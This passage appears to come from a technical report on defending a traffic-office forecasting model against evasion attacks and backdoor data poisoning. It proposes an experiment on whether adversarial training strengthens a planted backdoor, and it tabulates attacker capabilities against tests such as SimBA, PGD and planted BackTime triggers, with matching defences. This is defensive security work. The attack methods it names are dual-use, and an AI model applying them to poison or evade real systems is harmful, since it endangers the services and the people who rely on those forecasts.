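Work on images has continued. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), a theoretical paper, cites five studies of the trade-off. According to its summary of their general finding, models made robust to certain adversarial attacks "may become more vulnerable to backdoor attacks". *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) aims for a single defence against both threats.

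None of the time series studies described so far tests whether a defence against one threat changes a model's vulnerability to the other. Nguyen and colleagues adapted thirteen older defences to forecasting, but not adversarial training or randomized smoothing. They cite a certified backdoor defence based on smoothing but do not test it, and they report no evasion attacks on models trained with TimeGuard. It is therefore unknown whether the trade-off exists for forecasting models.

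The traffic office could use four training runs to test whether adversarial training strengthens a backdoor in its own model. It would train one model normally and one adversarially on a clean copy of the record, then do the same on a deliberately poisoned copy. It would measure each model's error on clean windows, on windows altered by an evasion attack, and on triggered windows, comparing the triggered forecasts with both the target pattern and the true values. If adversarial training brings the poisoned model's triggered forecasts closer to the target pattern, but not the clean model's, it has strengthened the backdoor. The office could then repeat the poisoned runs with TimeGuard's selection of training windows to see whether the two defences work together.

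### Choosing tests and defences by access

Until such results exist, the office should treat the threats separately and test for both after every change to the model. Which tests to run depends on what an attacker could realistically access.

| What the attacker can do | Tests for the traffic forecaster | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Query the model and alter a few live readings | SimBA on four ramp sensors, with random noise of the same size for comparison | Authenticated readings, a limit on queries, and checks between neighbouring ramps |
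| Use the weights and alter live readings | PGD from many random starts, and SimBA, both run against the defended model with one value per sensor and moment | The same protection for the feed, with adversarial training on a budget set in vehicles, and smoothing if its limits are narrow enough |
| Cause real traffic, without access to the data | Forecasts for past match days, road closures and simulated slowdowns, compared with the previous model's | Human review of large disagreements; authentication doesn't help |
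| Edit the archive and later alter live readings | BackTime and fixed random triggers planted in copies of the record, scored against both the target pattern and the truth | Authentication codes or a locked copy of the archive, and TimeGuard or fine-tuning on trusted data |
| Take part in training a model shared with other cities | Errors for each sensor and hour, compared with a model trained only on the office's own data | Use of the local model wherever the shared one does worse |
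| Train or deliver the finished model | The acceptance procedure, with a trigger search that the office has tried on planted backdoors | Retraining from a trusted version, or provisional use alongside the previous model |
| Deliver the model and alter live readings | Trigger search and evasion attack together, with PGD also started from each candidate trigger | Protection for both the feed and the model, and a repeat of both tests after any repair |
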